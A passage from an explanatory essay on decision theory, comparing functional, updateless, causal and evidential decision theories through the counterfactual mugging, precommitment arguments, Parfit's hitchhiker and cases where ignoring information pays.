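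*Functional decision theory* (FDT) builds on this idea. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that function. The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on it, and the lesion doesn't. (Yudkowsky and Soares also call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that puts them off smoking would not exist.)

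FDT is also updateless. A CDT agent conditions its model on what it observes, while an FDT agent uses the observation to determine which of its function's outputs to imagine varying. When it sees that the transparent box B is full, it considers what would happen if its function returned "take both" on the input "full". Omega would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so in that scenario the agent is most likely looking at an empty box. It therefore takes only box B. In the 2017 paper, the agent chooses a single output for the input it has received, as in Dai's first version, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a formulation that chooses whole policies.

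### Six theories on a grid

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates the two questions and combines their answers. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule R, which determines what the agent does after each observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases the prediction on how the agent decides.

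An updating agent evaluates D given its observations O. Under EDT it calculates E[U | D, O], and under CDT it calculates E[U | do(D), O], where "do" stands for an intervention. An updateless agent evaluates R and leaves O out, so the formulas become E[U | R] and E[U | do(R)]. The functional theories use the same formulas as the causal ones, but in a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence.

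The paper tests the six resulting theories on both versions of Newcomb's problem and on a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, which uses payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein, each twin gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a twin who defects alone gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. If the other twin cooperates with probability p, a CDT agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. An agent that expects its twin to make the same choice compares $2 with $1 and cooperates. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formulas for the counterfactual mugging.

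| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Identical twins | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take B only | Take both | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect | Refuse |
| FDT with updating | Take B only | Take both | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | Take B only | Take B only | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | Take B only | Take B only | Defect | Pay |
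| FDT | Take B only | Take B only | Cooperate | Pay |

In the counterfactual mugging, all three theories that update refuse and all three updateless theories pay. Tracking logical dependence isn't enough to make an agent pay. An FDT agent that updated on tails would accept that Omega's prediction depends on its answer, but it would see no value in a favourable prediction because it would know the coin had landed tails. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players observe nothing before they choose, so updating makes no difference and only the two causal theories defect.

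The entry for updateless CDT assumes, as the graph does, that the agent's decision rule is upstream of the prediction, so that changing the rule causes the prediction to change. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that this depends on when the agent is supposed to have chosen its policy and on how the predictor works. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after the agent is born. Policies have the same limit as signed contracts, in that a CDT agent that chooses its policy after Omega has made its prediction would refuse to pay, even if the coin is still in the air. An agent using FDT or updateless EDT would still pay, since neither theory requires the choice to come before the prediction.

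Updateless EDT and FDT agree throughout the table, and they agree more often than ordinary EDT and FDT do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case that shows why. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The agent knows all this. After the demand arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, to lose $100 million rather than $150 million. An updateless EDT agent compares policies instead. Its policy is evidence about when the demand will arrive but not about whether there is a scandal, so the chance of a scandal is 0.4% under either policy. A policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 ×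 $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million, so the updateless agent refuses.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion, and it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. FDT requires working out what would happen in a logically impossible case, where a function returns something other than its actual output. Nobody has a general method for doing this, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

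Dai's theory is harder to classify. The mechanised-graphs paper notes that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but groups it with FDT because both seem to rely on the same kind of dependence. UDT has the same gap as FDT, since Dai doesn't explain how the mathematical intuition arrives at judgments about this dependence. For the counterfactual mugging, though, the agent needs only the judgment that Omega's prediction varies with the agent's answer, which Nesov's story provides.

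## The argument from precommitment

An updateless agent pays Omega because it still gives the heads branch a weight of one half after seeing tails. This doesn't give someone who updates in the ordinary way a reason to stop. But such a person already accepts that they would gladly have committed to paying if they'd had the chance, and the usual argument for paying starts from there.

### The argument in steps

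1. Before the toss, an agent that knew about Omega's offer would bind itself to pay if asked.
2. It would be right to do so, because paying is the better policy by its prior.
3. The agent in Nesov's problem has the same goals and the same prior. It differs only in having had no chance to bind itself.
4. If an agent would rightly have bound itself to act in some way, it should act that way even when it is not bound.
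5. So the agent in Nesov's problem should pay.

CDT and EDT agents can accept the first three premises, although a CDT agent will add that the binding must come before Omega's prediction. Premise 4 needs more support. Binding changes the agent's situation by penalizing refusal or making it impossible. An unbound agent can keep its $100 without penalty. It would once have been happy to lose that option, but it isn't obvious why it should ignore the option now.

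Premise 4 is easier to accept in Newcomb's problem than in the counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes only box B, as if it had bound itself to do so, finds a million dollars inside. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that never bound itself to pay keeps its $100 if it refuses.

Arguments about premise 4 tend to be circular. Its defenders point out that agents who pay do better on average. Critics reply that this average includes a heads branch that the agent knows did not happen. The defenders answer that leaving the branch out assumes that updating is correct, which is what the two sides dispute. Both sides have a point, so premise 4 needs support that doesn't depend on assuming that updating is correct or incorrect.

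### What binding is worth

Binding raises an updating agent's expected winnings from $0 to $4,950, so an agent that values every dollar equally would pay up to $4,950 before the toss to be bound. At that price it would finish $5,050 ahead on heads and $5,050 behind on tails, which averages to the $0 it would expect without binding. A more cautious agent would pay less. If its utility were the logarithm of its wealth and it started with $10,000, it would pay at most about $3,750.

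The value of binding also depends on when the agent can bind itself. The figures below assume that Omega is a perfect predictor and foresees any binding.

| When the agent can bind itself | Worth to a CDT agent | Worth to an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes its prediction | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| After the prediction, before the agent learns the result | −$50 | $4,950 |
| After the agent learns that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

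In the middle row, the CDT agent considers only the 50% chance of losing $100, while the EDT agent treats its decision to precommit as good evidence of what Omega has already predicted.

An updateless agent would pay nothing to be bound, since it would hand over the $100 anyway. Yudkowsky argues more generally from this kind of difference, drawing on the philosopher Edward McClennen's point that binding usually uses up resources. An agent that can stick to its plans without being bound saves those resources. Yudkowsky considers it better still for an agent to have a decision rule that gives the same answer whenever it is applied, so the agent needs no resolve.

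Yudkowsky also proposes a test for when a wish to bind oneself reveals a fault in the decision rule. The test applies to problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does, not on when it decides. In Newcomb's problem, someone who resolved last week to take only box B gets the same million as someone who decides on the spot. If an agent would pay to decide early in such a problem, Yudkowsky counts it as dynamically inconsistent. A CDT agent can object that only the early decision causes the million to be there, but Yudkowsky thinks only outcomes should matter.

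The counterfactual mugging meets this condition too. An agent that signed a contract and an agent that pays on the spot both get $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails. This is the best support for premise 4 so far, because it gives a reason to treat bound and unbound agents alike. But it shows only that the two kinds of payer do equally well. After tails, an updating agent compares payers with refusers, and the refusers do better.

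### Three ways to bind oneself

The simplest way to precommit is an outside contract like the one Nesov describes, which leaves the agent's decision rule unchanged. But a contract needs someone to enforce it, and the agent has to know about the deal in advance.

An agent that can edit its own decision rule could replace "maximise expected utility given what I know" with a rule that requires it to pay. It would then hand over the $100 without the threat of a penalty. The new rule can be general enough to cover offers the agent has never heard of. This method suits a computer program better than a person.

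People have to rely on resolve. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied thinks people can make such a commitment because they already do something similar when they tell themselves in the evening to get up early and then do it despite not feeling like it in the morning.

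Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several arguments that a rational agent can do this. According to some, it may be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others distinguish evaluating an action from evaluating a way of deliberating, and conclude that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against one's present preferences. The second kind of argument is very close to premise 4, and a critic can object to it in the same way, by agreeing that the way of deliberating is good to have but denying that this makes each act it recommends rational.

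Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that binding can mean either extra options or extra willpower. Only extra options help an agent that never departs from standard decision theory. If such an agent plans to do what the theory recommends, willpower changes nothing. If it plans to do something else, it won't carry out the plan, because doing so would depart from the theory. Resolving to pay Omega therefore partly changes the agent's decision rule, even if it feels like keeping a promise.

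### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard comparison is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Schmied's version, you are in the desert without money and will soon die of thirst. Omega finds you and will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you'll pay it $1,000 when you get there. Omega can't force you to pay. It drives you to the city, and you now stand in front of a cash machine.

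An agent that updates on having reached the city would keep the money, because paying would only lose it $1,000. Omega foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. If survival is worth $1 million to the agent, one that would pay ends up with the equivalent of $999,000, while one that would refuse ends up with nothing. Most people who think about this case want to be agents that pay, which seems to suggest that they should pay in the counterfactual mugging as well.

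The two cases differ in who benefits. The hitchhiker who pays $1,000 is the person whose life Omega saved. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays has received nothing and never will, and the $10,000 would have gone to the agent's counterpart in the heads case. A perfect Omega also never brings a refuser to the city, so no hitchhiker gets there and keeps the $1,000. In the counterfactual mugging, refusers do meet Omega when the coin lands tails, and they end up $100 richer than payers.

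Abram Demski's labels for the two kinds of case, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, are "all-upside" and "mixed-upside". The hitchhiker gives an agent a good reason to follow a policy that makes its actual life go better, even if one step of the policy looks like a loss when it comes. It gives no reason to follow a policy that has made the agent's actual life go worse. (Gratitude and fairness also count in favour of paying a driver who has saved your life, and they may explain some of the pull of the case.)

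### Rewriting one's own decision rule

A more theoretical argument for paying appeals to *reflective consistency*. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not replace it when given the chance. A CDT or EDT agent that expected to meet Omega would replace its rule with one that pays, so neither theory is reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* argues that both kinds of agent would choose to imitate timeless decision theory on a large class of problems. But an agent using timeless decision theory still updates on what it observes, so it refuses to pay Omega, and it would also want to replace its rule if it expected counterfactual muggings.

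An agent may want to replace a rule even when nothing is wrong with it. Meacham notes that the agent may expect to forget something important or to acquire different values, or may doubt that it will follow the rule when the time comes. For instance, someone who knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget this before betting on it would want to become a person who always bets on heads. None of these reasons applies to the counterfactual mugging. The agent expects to learn something true, keep its goals and follow its rule perfectly, but it still wants a different rule, so the rule does seem defective.

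An agent that rewrites itself, however, uses the probabilities it has at the time. Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon. If it already knows that yesterday's coin landed tails, it has no reason to write a rule that pays for that toss. It does have good reason to include a toss that Omega will make tomorrow, after predicting the agent's answer tonight. If Omega predicted the agent's answer this morning and the agent doesn't know the result of the toss, a CDT agent will leave that toss out of its rule and an EDT agent in the same position will include it, as the middle row of the earlier table implies.

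Writers on this topic call the results "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT". *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a LessWrong post, explains how they differ and highlights agents "born into" the problem, whom Omega approaches before they have modified themselves. Becoming Son of CDT or Son of EDT at that point would give them no reason to pay.

Reflective consistency therefore supports paying in future cases, but it doesn't support premise 4 for an agent that has already seen tails. It also doesn't single out an agent that ignores everything it has ever learned, because an agent that rewrote itself at noon to follow the policy that looked best at noon will be just as reflectively consistent.

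One reply is that anyone who thinks about the counterfactual mugging as a puzzle is in the position of the agent before the toss. Such a person can see that paying is the better policy, and the purpose of thinking about decision theory is to guide later choices. That is a sensible reason to decide now to pay if Omega ever appears. But Nesov's agent may not have considered the matter until Omega asks for the money, so someone who decides in advance is not quite in the same position.

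### A request on both sides of the coin

Some LessWrong users looked for a case that would show what is wrong with refusing to pay, without assuming that an agent should care about branches that didn't happen. Their best candidate is the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin and tells the agent the result. This time it asks for $100 however the coin lands, and it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent has four possible policies.

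| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent treats its answer on tails as fixed, refusing saves it $100 whatever that answer is. The same reasoning applies if the coin lands tails, so an agent that reasons this way always refuses and gets nothing. If it always paid, it would actually receive $9,900 whichever way the coin landed.

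Comparing whole policies doesn't help an agent that still updates. After heads, the most profitable policy is to pay only on tails, which yields $10,000, so the agent refuses to pay. After tails, the most profitable policy is to pay only on heads, so the agent also refuses. Each policy depends on the agent being willing to pay if the coin had landed the other way, but in that case the agent would have switched policies and refused.

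This is a real difficulty for the view that an agent can ignore what it would have done had it observed something else, but it doesn't show that the agent should pay in the original problem. The two-sided case can give an updating agent a different reason to pay, because its answers on heads and tails probably come from the same reasoning. Let a be the probability that an agent that pays on heads would also have paid on tails, and let b be the probability that an agent that refuses on heads would have paid on tails. For an EDT agent that has seen heads, paying is worth $10,000 × a − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000 × b, so it should pay if a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. The argument resembles the one for taking only box B in Newcomb's problem, and it doesn't require the agent to care about the tails branch for its own sake.

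In the one-sided case, Omega gives no reward on tails, so the correlation between the agent's answers makes no difference. An agent can consistently pay in the two-sided case and refuse in the one-sided case.

A defender of the argument accepted this and suggested that Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that the agent couldn't assume it would give the same answer to both requests. The change makes little difference. An EDT agent that had seen tails would now need a gap of two percentage points, and with $10,000 on offer it would be strange to regard the answers as unrelated.

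Even if the answers were unrelated, the two-sided case would establish less than its defenders want. In that case, always paying beats always refusing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so an agent can prefer it without weighting the two outcomes. In Nesov's problem, paying is better on heads and refusing is better on tails, so the agent can't rank the policies without weighting the outcomes. To do that, it must again choose between the prior and the updated probabilities.

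### Whether the rule is at fault

Critics of premise 4 have a defence from a 2004 paper by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They discuss cases in which standard decision theory leads an agent to disaster one sensible step at a time. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Taking any single piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many, so she should take it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

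In a passage that Meacham quotes, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". On this view, Eve's decision theory is fine, and her problem is that she can't bind herself. Meacham turns this into a general *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. An updating agent that misses out on Omega's $10,000 could likewise say that it would have bound itself but never had the chance.

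Meacham rejects the principle and compares it to a defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must choose between going to Damascus and going to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is already waiting in the city where it expects him to go. As soon as he leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. Some defenders of CDT reply that the instability goes away if the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Meacham answers that this would be a different problem, in which the man has an even chance of surviving. Likewise, he argues, if Eve would be all right if she could bind herself, that shows only that she would be all right in a different situation.

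The Binding Principle also has an awkward consequence for CDT. If Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, a CDT agent would see no point in binding itself even if it could. The principle wouldn't excuse its failure to get the $10,000, because that failure wouldn't be due to a lack of opportunity. Meacham makes the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem, where the principle excuses EDT's losses with transparent boxes but not CDT's losses in the ordinary version.

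There is a more modest principle that Meacham does find plausible. If *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame a particular rule for failing to avoid it. But some rules can, and Meacham constructs one, called *cohesive decision theory*. It tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. Let a comprehensive strategy, CS, assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

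CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for world w, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. The supposition can be evidential or causal, which gives two versions of the theory. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it prescribes for the present problem. Nesov's agent therefore makes the same comparison as before the toss, and pays.

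Like UDT, this rule applies even to an agent that has never made a plan. Meacham describes the theories of McClennen, Michael Bratman and David Gauthier, by contrast, as requiring an earlier plan or commitment. Nesov's agent has made neither, so an obligation to keep to one's plans doesn't apply to it.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. Meacham replies that they are assuming that reasonable acts are the ones that maximise expected utility by current probabilities, which is false according to cohesive decision theory. Meacham judges a decision rule by whether it gives the intuitively correct answers.

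That is a fair answer for Eve, whose case has an obviously bad ending. It is much weaker for the counterfactual mugging, where intuitions are divided and many people find paying absurd. Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has strange results of its own. Under that theory, an alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she believes she will probably drink once there. Meacham also allows that standard decision theory may still be the best overall. The reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne shows that being unable to bind oneself is no excuse, but an updating agent that refuses to pay after tails may not think that refusing was a mistake.

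### Other reasons to act like an updateless agent

If premise 4 isn't justified on its own, a person who updates might still act like an updateless agent for some other reason. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes four reasons that could move someone who doesn't already accept UDT. One is the commitment to become Son of CDT or Son of EDT, but it doesn't apply to anyone born into the problem, who had no earlier chance to commit.

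The agent may also simply care about what happens in the heads branch. It then has a reason to pay even if it first hears of Omega after the coin lands tails, as long as it gives enough credence to the existence of a world where it was born into the other branch. This doesn't work for an ordinary CDT agent, because its payment has no causal effect on that world. It also makes paying depend on what the agent happens to care about, and an agent that doesn't care about the heads branch would have no reason to start.

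A third reason is that the agent may suspect it is Omega's simulation, which can persuade even a CDT agent. According to the post, this reason may not be as simple as it sounds. A rough, low-compute simulation might not choose as the original would. Omega could also learn how an agent reasons by simulating a version with different goals, such as one that wants staplers instead of paperclips. That version would have no interest in earning anything for the original.

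The remaining motivation for UDT is dissatisfaction with the alternatives. Someone may reject CDT because it recommends taking both boxes, and EDT because it recommends paying certain blackmailers, and so arrive at UDT by elimination. According to the post, most of the support for this route comes from the difficulties that updating theories have with *anthropic reasoning*, which concerns what an agent should infer from the fact that it exists and is observing something. Under certain combinations of decision theory and anthropic theory, a bettor can lead the agent into a guaranteed loss. This is a reason to be suspicious of updating in general, and it has little to do with whether one would have wanted to precommit. The post leaves open whether updating theories can overcome these difficulties.

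Schmied gives up the claim that paying is rational. Decision theory still covers which choices are rational, while Schmied's "commitment theory" studies "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". Someone who has made the great commitment pays Omega out of something like loyalty to their past self, and can agree with the critics that paying is a mistake by the ordinary standard. Schmied argues that commitment theory gives the same practical advice as FDT without FDT's stranger claims about controlling the past.

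Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good", since it can only be good to commit to whatever it would be good to have committed to. This is true if the commitment covers information that the agent has yet to receive. A commenter on the post doubted that the argument extends to information the agent already has, because committing to ignore that information looks bad by the agent's current decision theory. An agent that makes the commitment after learning that the coin landed tails would be giving away $100. Another worry is that a CDT agent making the commitment would become Son of CDT rather than an FDT agent. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for predictions made before the commitment to make a difference.

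In a LessWrong comment on Schmied's post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Wei Dai objected that it is too soon to give up the word "rational". Dai wants to keep looking for an account on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that the idea was mainly a way to make progress in conversation, and that one could instead say that rationality has two facets. Schmied had already said in a footnote to the post that the framing ultimately fails, because a full justification has to deal with metaphysical questions about alternate realities.

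Kenny Easwaran, who had reported von Korff's story of the beggar and the god in 2007, also commented on the post. Easwaran thinks CDT is right about which act is rational, and FDT is right about which decision algorithm it is rational to have. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that a rational algorithm can produce irrational acts, contrary to what people expect. Someone who agrees can accept that it was rational to become an agent that pays Omega and still deny that it is rational to pay.

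## When knowing less, or revealing less, pays

An agent that updates would do better in the counterfactual mugging if it fixed its answer without ever learning how the coin landed. But Nesov's agent knows the coin landed tails and pays Omega anyway, so paying is not a way of valuing ignorance. In some other problems, people do benefit from not knowing something, from keeping it secret, or from being hard to predict, even by their own future selves. The phrase "ignoring information" can cover all of these, although they work in different ways and affect different people.

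### Four ways to ignore information

*Staying ignorant* means never learning a fact. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews why people do this. One of its examples, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a union leader who chooses not to ask the workers whether they would accept management's first offer. A leader who doesn't know how little the workers would settle for can bargain harder.

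*Restraint* means learning a fact but sticking to a plan that doesn't depend on it. Suppose you have arranged to meet a friend at a pizzeria, and on the way you notice a better one. You still go to the one you agreed on, because eating with your friend matters more to you than having better pizza.

*Concealment* means behaving the same way whatever the fact is, so that nobody can work it out from your behaviour. A government agency does this if it answers every question about secret programmes by saying that it can neither confirm nor deny them. If it gave that answer only when there was a programme, the answer would reveal that the programme existed.

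*Randomising* means choosing an action by chance. A footballer taking a penalty benefits from choosing a side at random, because a goalkeeper who could predict the choice would save more shots.

| | What it achieves | Whom it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Staying ignorant | Nobody can act on the fact or exploit your knowing it | Your later self, or a rival |
| Restraint | The plan that was best in advance survives | Anyone who relies on your plan or predicts it |
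| Concealment | Others can't infer the fact | An observer who reasons about your behaviour |
| Randomising | Nobody can foresee the action | An opponent who gains by foreseeing it |

Paying Omega is an act of restraint. The other three can sometimes replace or support restraint, but they can also make things worse.

People also avoid information simply because it would upset them, whatever they did in response. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered people tests for two types of herpes. Of the participants, 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder type, and 16% did so for the more serious one. This is a different kind of exception to Good's theorem from Omega's offer, and it has little bearing on whether to pay Omega.

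### A card game about secrets

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski, described a game in 2018 in which a player needs restraint to conceal information. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to player B. B then names a probability p that the card is high. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is. B loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so B does best by naming the probability B actually believes. They play only once. B can't see A's face but is very good at working out how A reasons.

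A has four policies, leaving randomising aside for the moment.

| A's policy | A's loss with a low card | A's loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only high cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show the card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If A shows only low cards, B infers that a hidden card is high and names p = 1, so A loses $1. If A never shows the card, B learns nothing from a hidden card and names p = 1/2 each time. Never showing the card is therefore the best policy. But when A sees a low card, showing it would cut the loss from $0.25 to nothing, and A could not suffer for it later because there is no second game.

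This is the counterfactual mugging at lower stakes, with a low card in place of tails. Hiding a low card loses A $0.25, and the same policy saves $0.75 when the card is high. Unlike in the mugging, nobody is making A an offer. B only wants to guess correctly, whereas a reader may suspect Omega of some kind of trick. The problem arises because A wants to be able to keep a secret.

No policy does better than concealment. B's estimates are accurate, so they average one half over many cards whatever A's policy is. The average of p² equals the square of that average plus the variance of p, which measures how much B's estimates spread out. A's average loss is therefore $0.25 plus the variance, which is lowest when B's estimate is always one half, as it is under concealment. If A instead showed half of the low cards at random, B's estimate for a hidden card would be two thirds, and A would lose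 about $0.33 on average.

The game also differs from the mugging in that concealment is the better policy at any odds. If the chance of a high card is h, a player who never shows the card loses h² on average, while one who shows only low cards loses h, which is larger unless h is 0 or 1.

Always concealing is better for A only if B is a reasonably good judge of character. Suppose that when a card is hidden, B names one half if A always conceals and b if A shows low cards. Always concealing costs A $0.25, and showing low cards costs b²/2 dollars on average, so concealing is better only if b is above about 0.71. If B couldn't tell the two kinds of player apart and named one half for both, showing low cards would cost $0.125 on average, and A would do better to show them.

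Anyone who wants to conceal high cards has to conceal low ones too, so people who refuse to answer a question may have nothing important to hide.

### A group that updates its way to a worse plan

In the card game, A knows the card for certain. Information that is only probable can cause the same trouble, even in a group of people who all want the same thing.

The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a problem of this kind in a comment that begins *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* Yudkowsky had posed a puzzle about copies of one person waking up in green or red rooms. Psy-Kosh showed that the puzzle doesn't depend on copying by replacing the copies with 20 ordinary people who draw marbles from a bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or 18 red and 2 green. Everyone who draws green votes on a proposal, and the result depends on whether they all agree.

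A later version has ten people and simpler payoffs. Someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, nine randomly chosen people become deciders, and on heads only one does. People learn whether they are deciders but nothing about anyone else. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, a charity gets nothing. Otherwise it gets the following amounts.

| Every decider says | Tails, nine deciders | Heads, one decider | Average |
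|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $1,000 | $100 | $550 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

All ten want the charity to get as much as possible. If they discuss it beforehand, they will agree to say nay.

Now suppose one of them, Maria, finds out that she is a decider. On tails she had a 90% chance of becoming one and on heads a 10% chance, so the probability of tails is now 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If all the deciders say yea, the charity can expect 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every other decider can do the same calculation, but if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

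Maria's 90% is correct, and $910 is the correct average for the cases in which she is a decider. In the other half of cases she isn't one, and the coin probably landed heads. A group that says yea then raises only 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190 on average, so saying yea raises an average of $550 across all cases. If Maria says yea because of the $910, she leaves out the cases in which other people follow the same reasoning without her. Compared with yea, saying nay raises $210 less on average when she is a decider and $510 more when she isn't.

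*SUDT*, a LessWrong post on a simplified version of updateless decision theory, calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging". Nesov's agent pays for the sake of a branch that its observation has ruled out, while Maria says nay largely because of cases that her observation has only made unlikely.

The post gives a much starker example of the conflict. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing tails. On tails it asks all of them how the coin landed, and on heads it asks one of them, picked at random. It destroys the world unless everyone it asks answers correctly. Anyone asked should be about 99.9% sure that the coin landed tails. But the world has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving if everyone plans to answer "tails", compared with 999 in 1,000 if everyone plans to answer "heads". Over a thousand typical tosses, about a million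 people would be right to say "tails" and 999 would be wrong, but each of the 999 would be the only person asked on that toss.

The charity loses money when Maria both updates and assumes that the other deciders will choose as she does. Updating alone doesn't cause the mistake. Suppose she is a CDT agent who updates but expects the others to keep to the agreement. She then says nay, because nay is worth $700 and yea is worth only $10, since yea causes a disagreement on tails and raises $100 on heads. Assuming that others will choose as they do helps agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, but here it makes Maria count the tails branch too heavily. She gives tails nine times the weight of heads because it contains nine deciders, and then credits her own answer with everything those nine achieve together.

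One can correct the calculation while keeping the 90% probability of tails. If Maria takes credit for only a ninth of the donation on tails, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000 ÷ 9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay is worth 0.9 × $700 ÷ 9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Or one can change the rules so that only one randomly chosen decider's answer counts. Maria then has a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen whether the coin lands heads or tails. Given that her answer counts, the odds are even, so nay is better. Both corrections give heads and tails equal weight, as the group did when it made its plan.

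Maria therefore needs restraint, which doesn't require deceiving herself about the coin. A commenter in Psy-Kosh's thread makes the same distinction about a two-marble version, writing that an odd payout scheme "may alter some decisions, but not magically change my epistemology".

### Why randomising doesn't help with Omega

Omega rewards a policy that it can predict, so an agent gains nothing by making itself harder to read. Suppose an agent pays on tails with probability r, and Omega, which knows r but not how the randomising will come out, hands over the $10,000 on heads with the same probability. The agent's expected winnings are

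½ × r × $10,000 − ½ × r × $100 = $4,950r.

An agent's expected winnings rise linearly with its probability of paying, from $0 if it always refuses to $4,950 if it always pays. An agent that tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to pay can expect $2,475. Each percentage point decrease in the probability of paying lowers expected winnings by $49.50.

Being predictable hurts a penalty taker, because the goalkeeper can use a correct prediction to stop the goal, but it helps someone who would pay Omega, because Omega gives money to people it correctly predicts would pay.

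An agent could gain a little from randomising if Omega's rule were cruder. If Omega paid the full $10,000 whenever it thought the agent would probably pay, an agent that paid just over half the time could expect almost $4,975, compared with $4,950 for always paying. Under other rules, randomising can be disastrous. In the *SUDT* version of the mugging, the world is at stake instead of money, and Omega destroys the world if it can't confidently predict the agent's answer.

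Randomising is just as bad for Maria's group, because it needs unanimity. If each decider chose yea or nay with equal probability, the nine deciders on tails would almost never all agree, and the charity would get about $202 on average.

Choosing at random can help people who share a goal when they need to act differently and can't communicate. Suppose ten people each say yea or nay, and a charity gets $1,000 for every yea unless all ten say yea, in which case it gets nothing. If they all reason alike and choose with certainty, they raise nothing. If each says yea with probability p, they raise $1,000 × (10p − 10p¹⁰) on average. The best p is about 0.77, which raises nearly $7,000 on average. The copies in Dai's example, who had to choose different options, could use the numbers they had received, but people without such labels have to rely on chance.

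### News that destroys insurance

Long before Nesov described Omega, economists had shown that free and accurate information can do harm. The best-known result comes from *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), in which Hirshleifer imagines a world with a single good, corn, and two possible future states. People can trade claims to corn in either state in perfect markets. At first nobody can produce anything, so trade only redistributes the corn that already exists.

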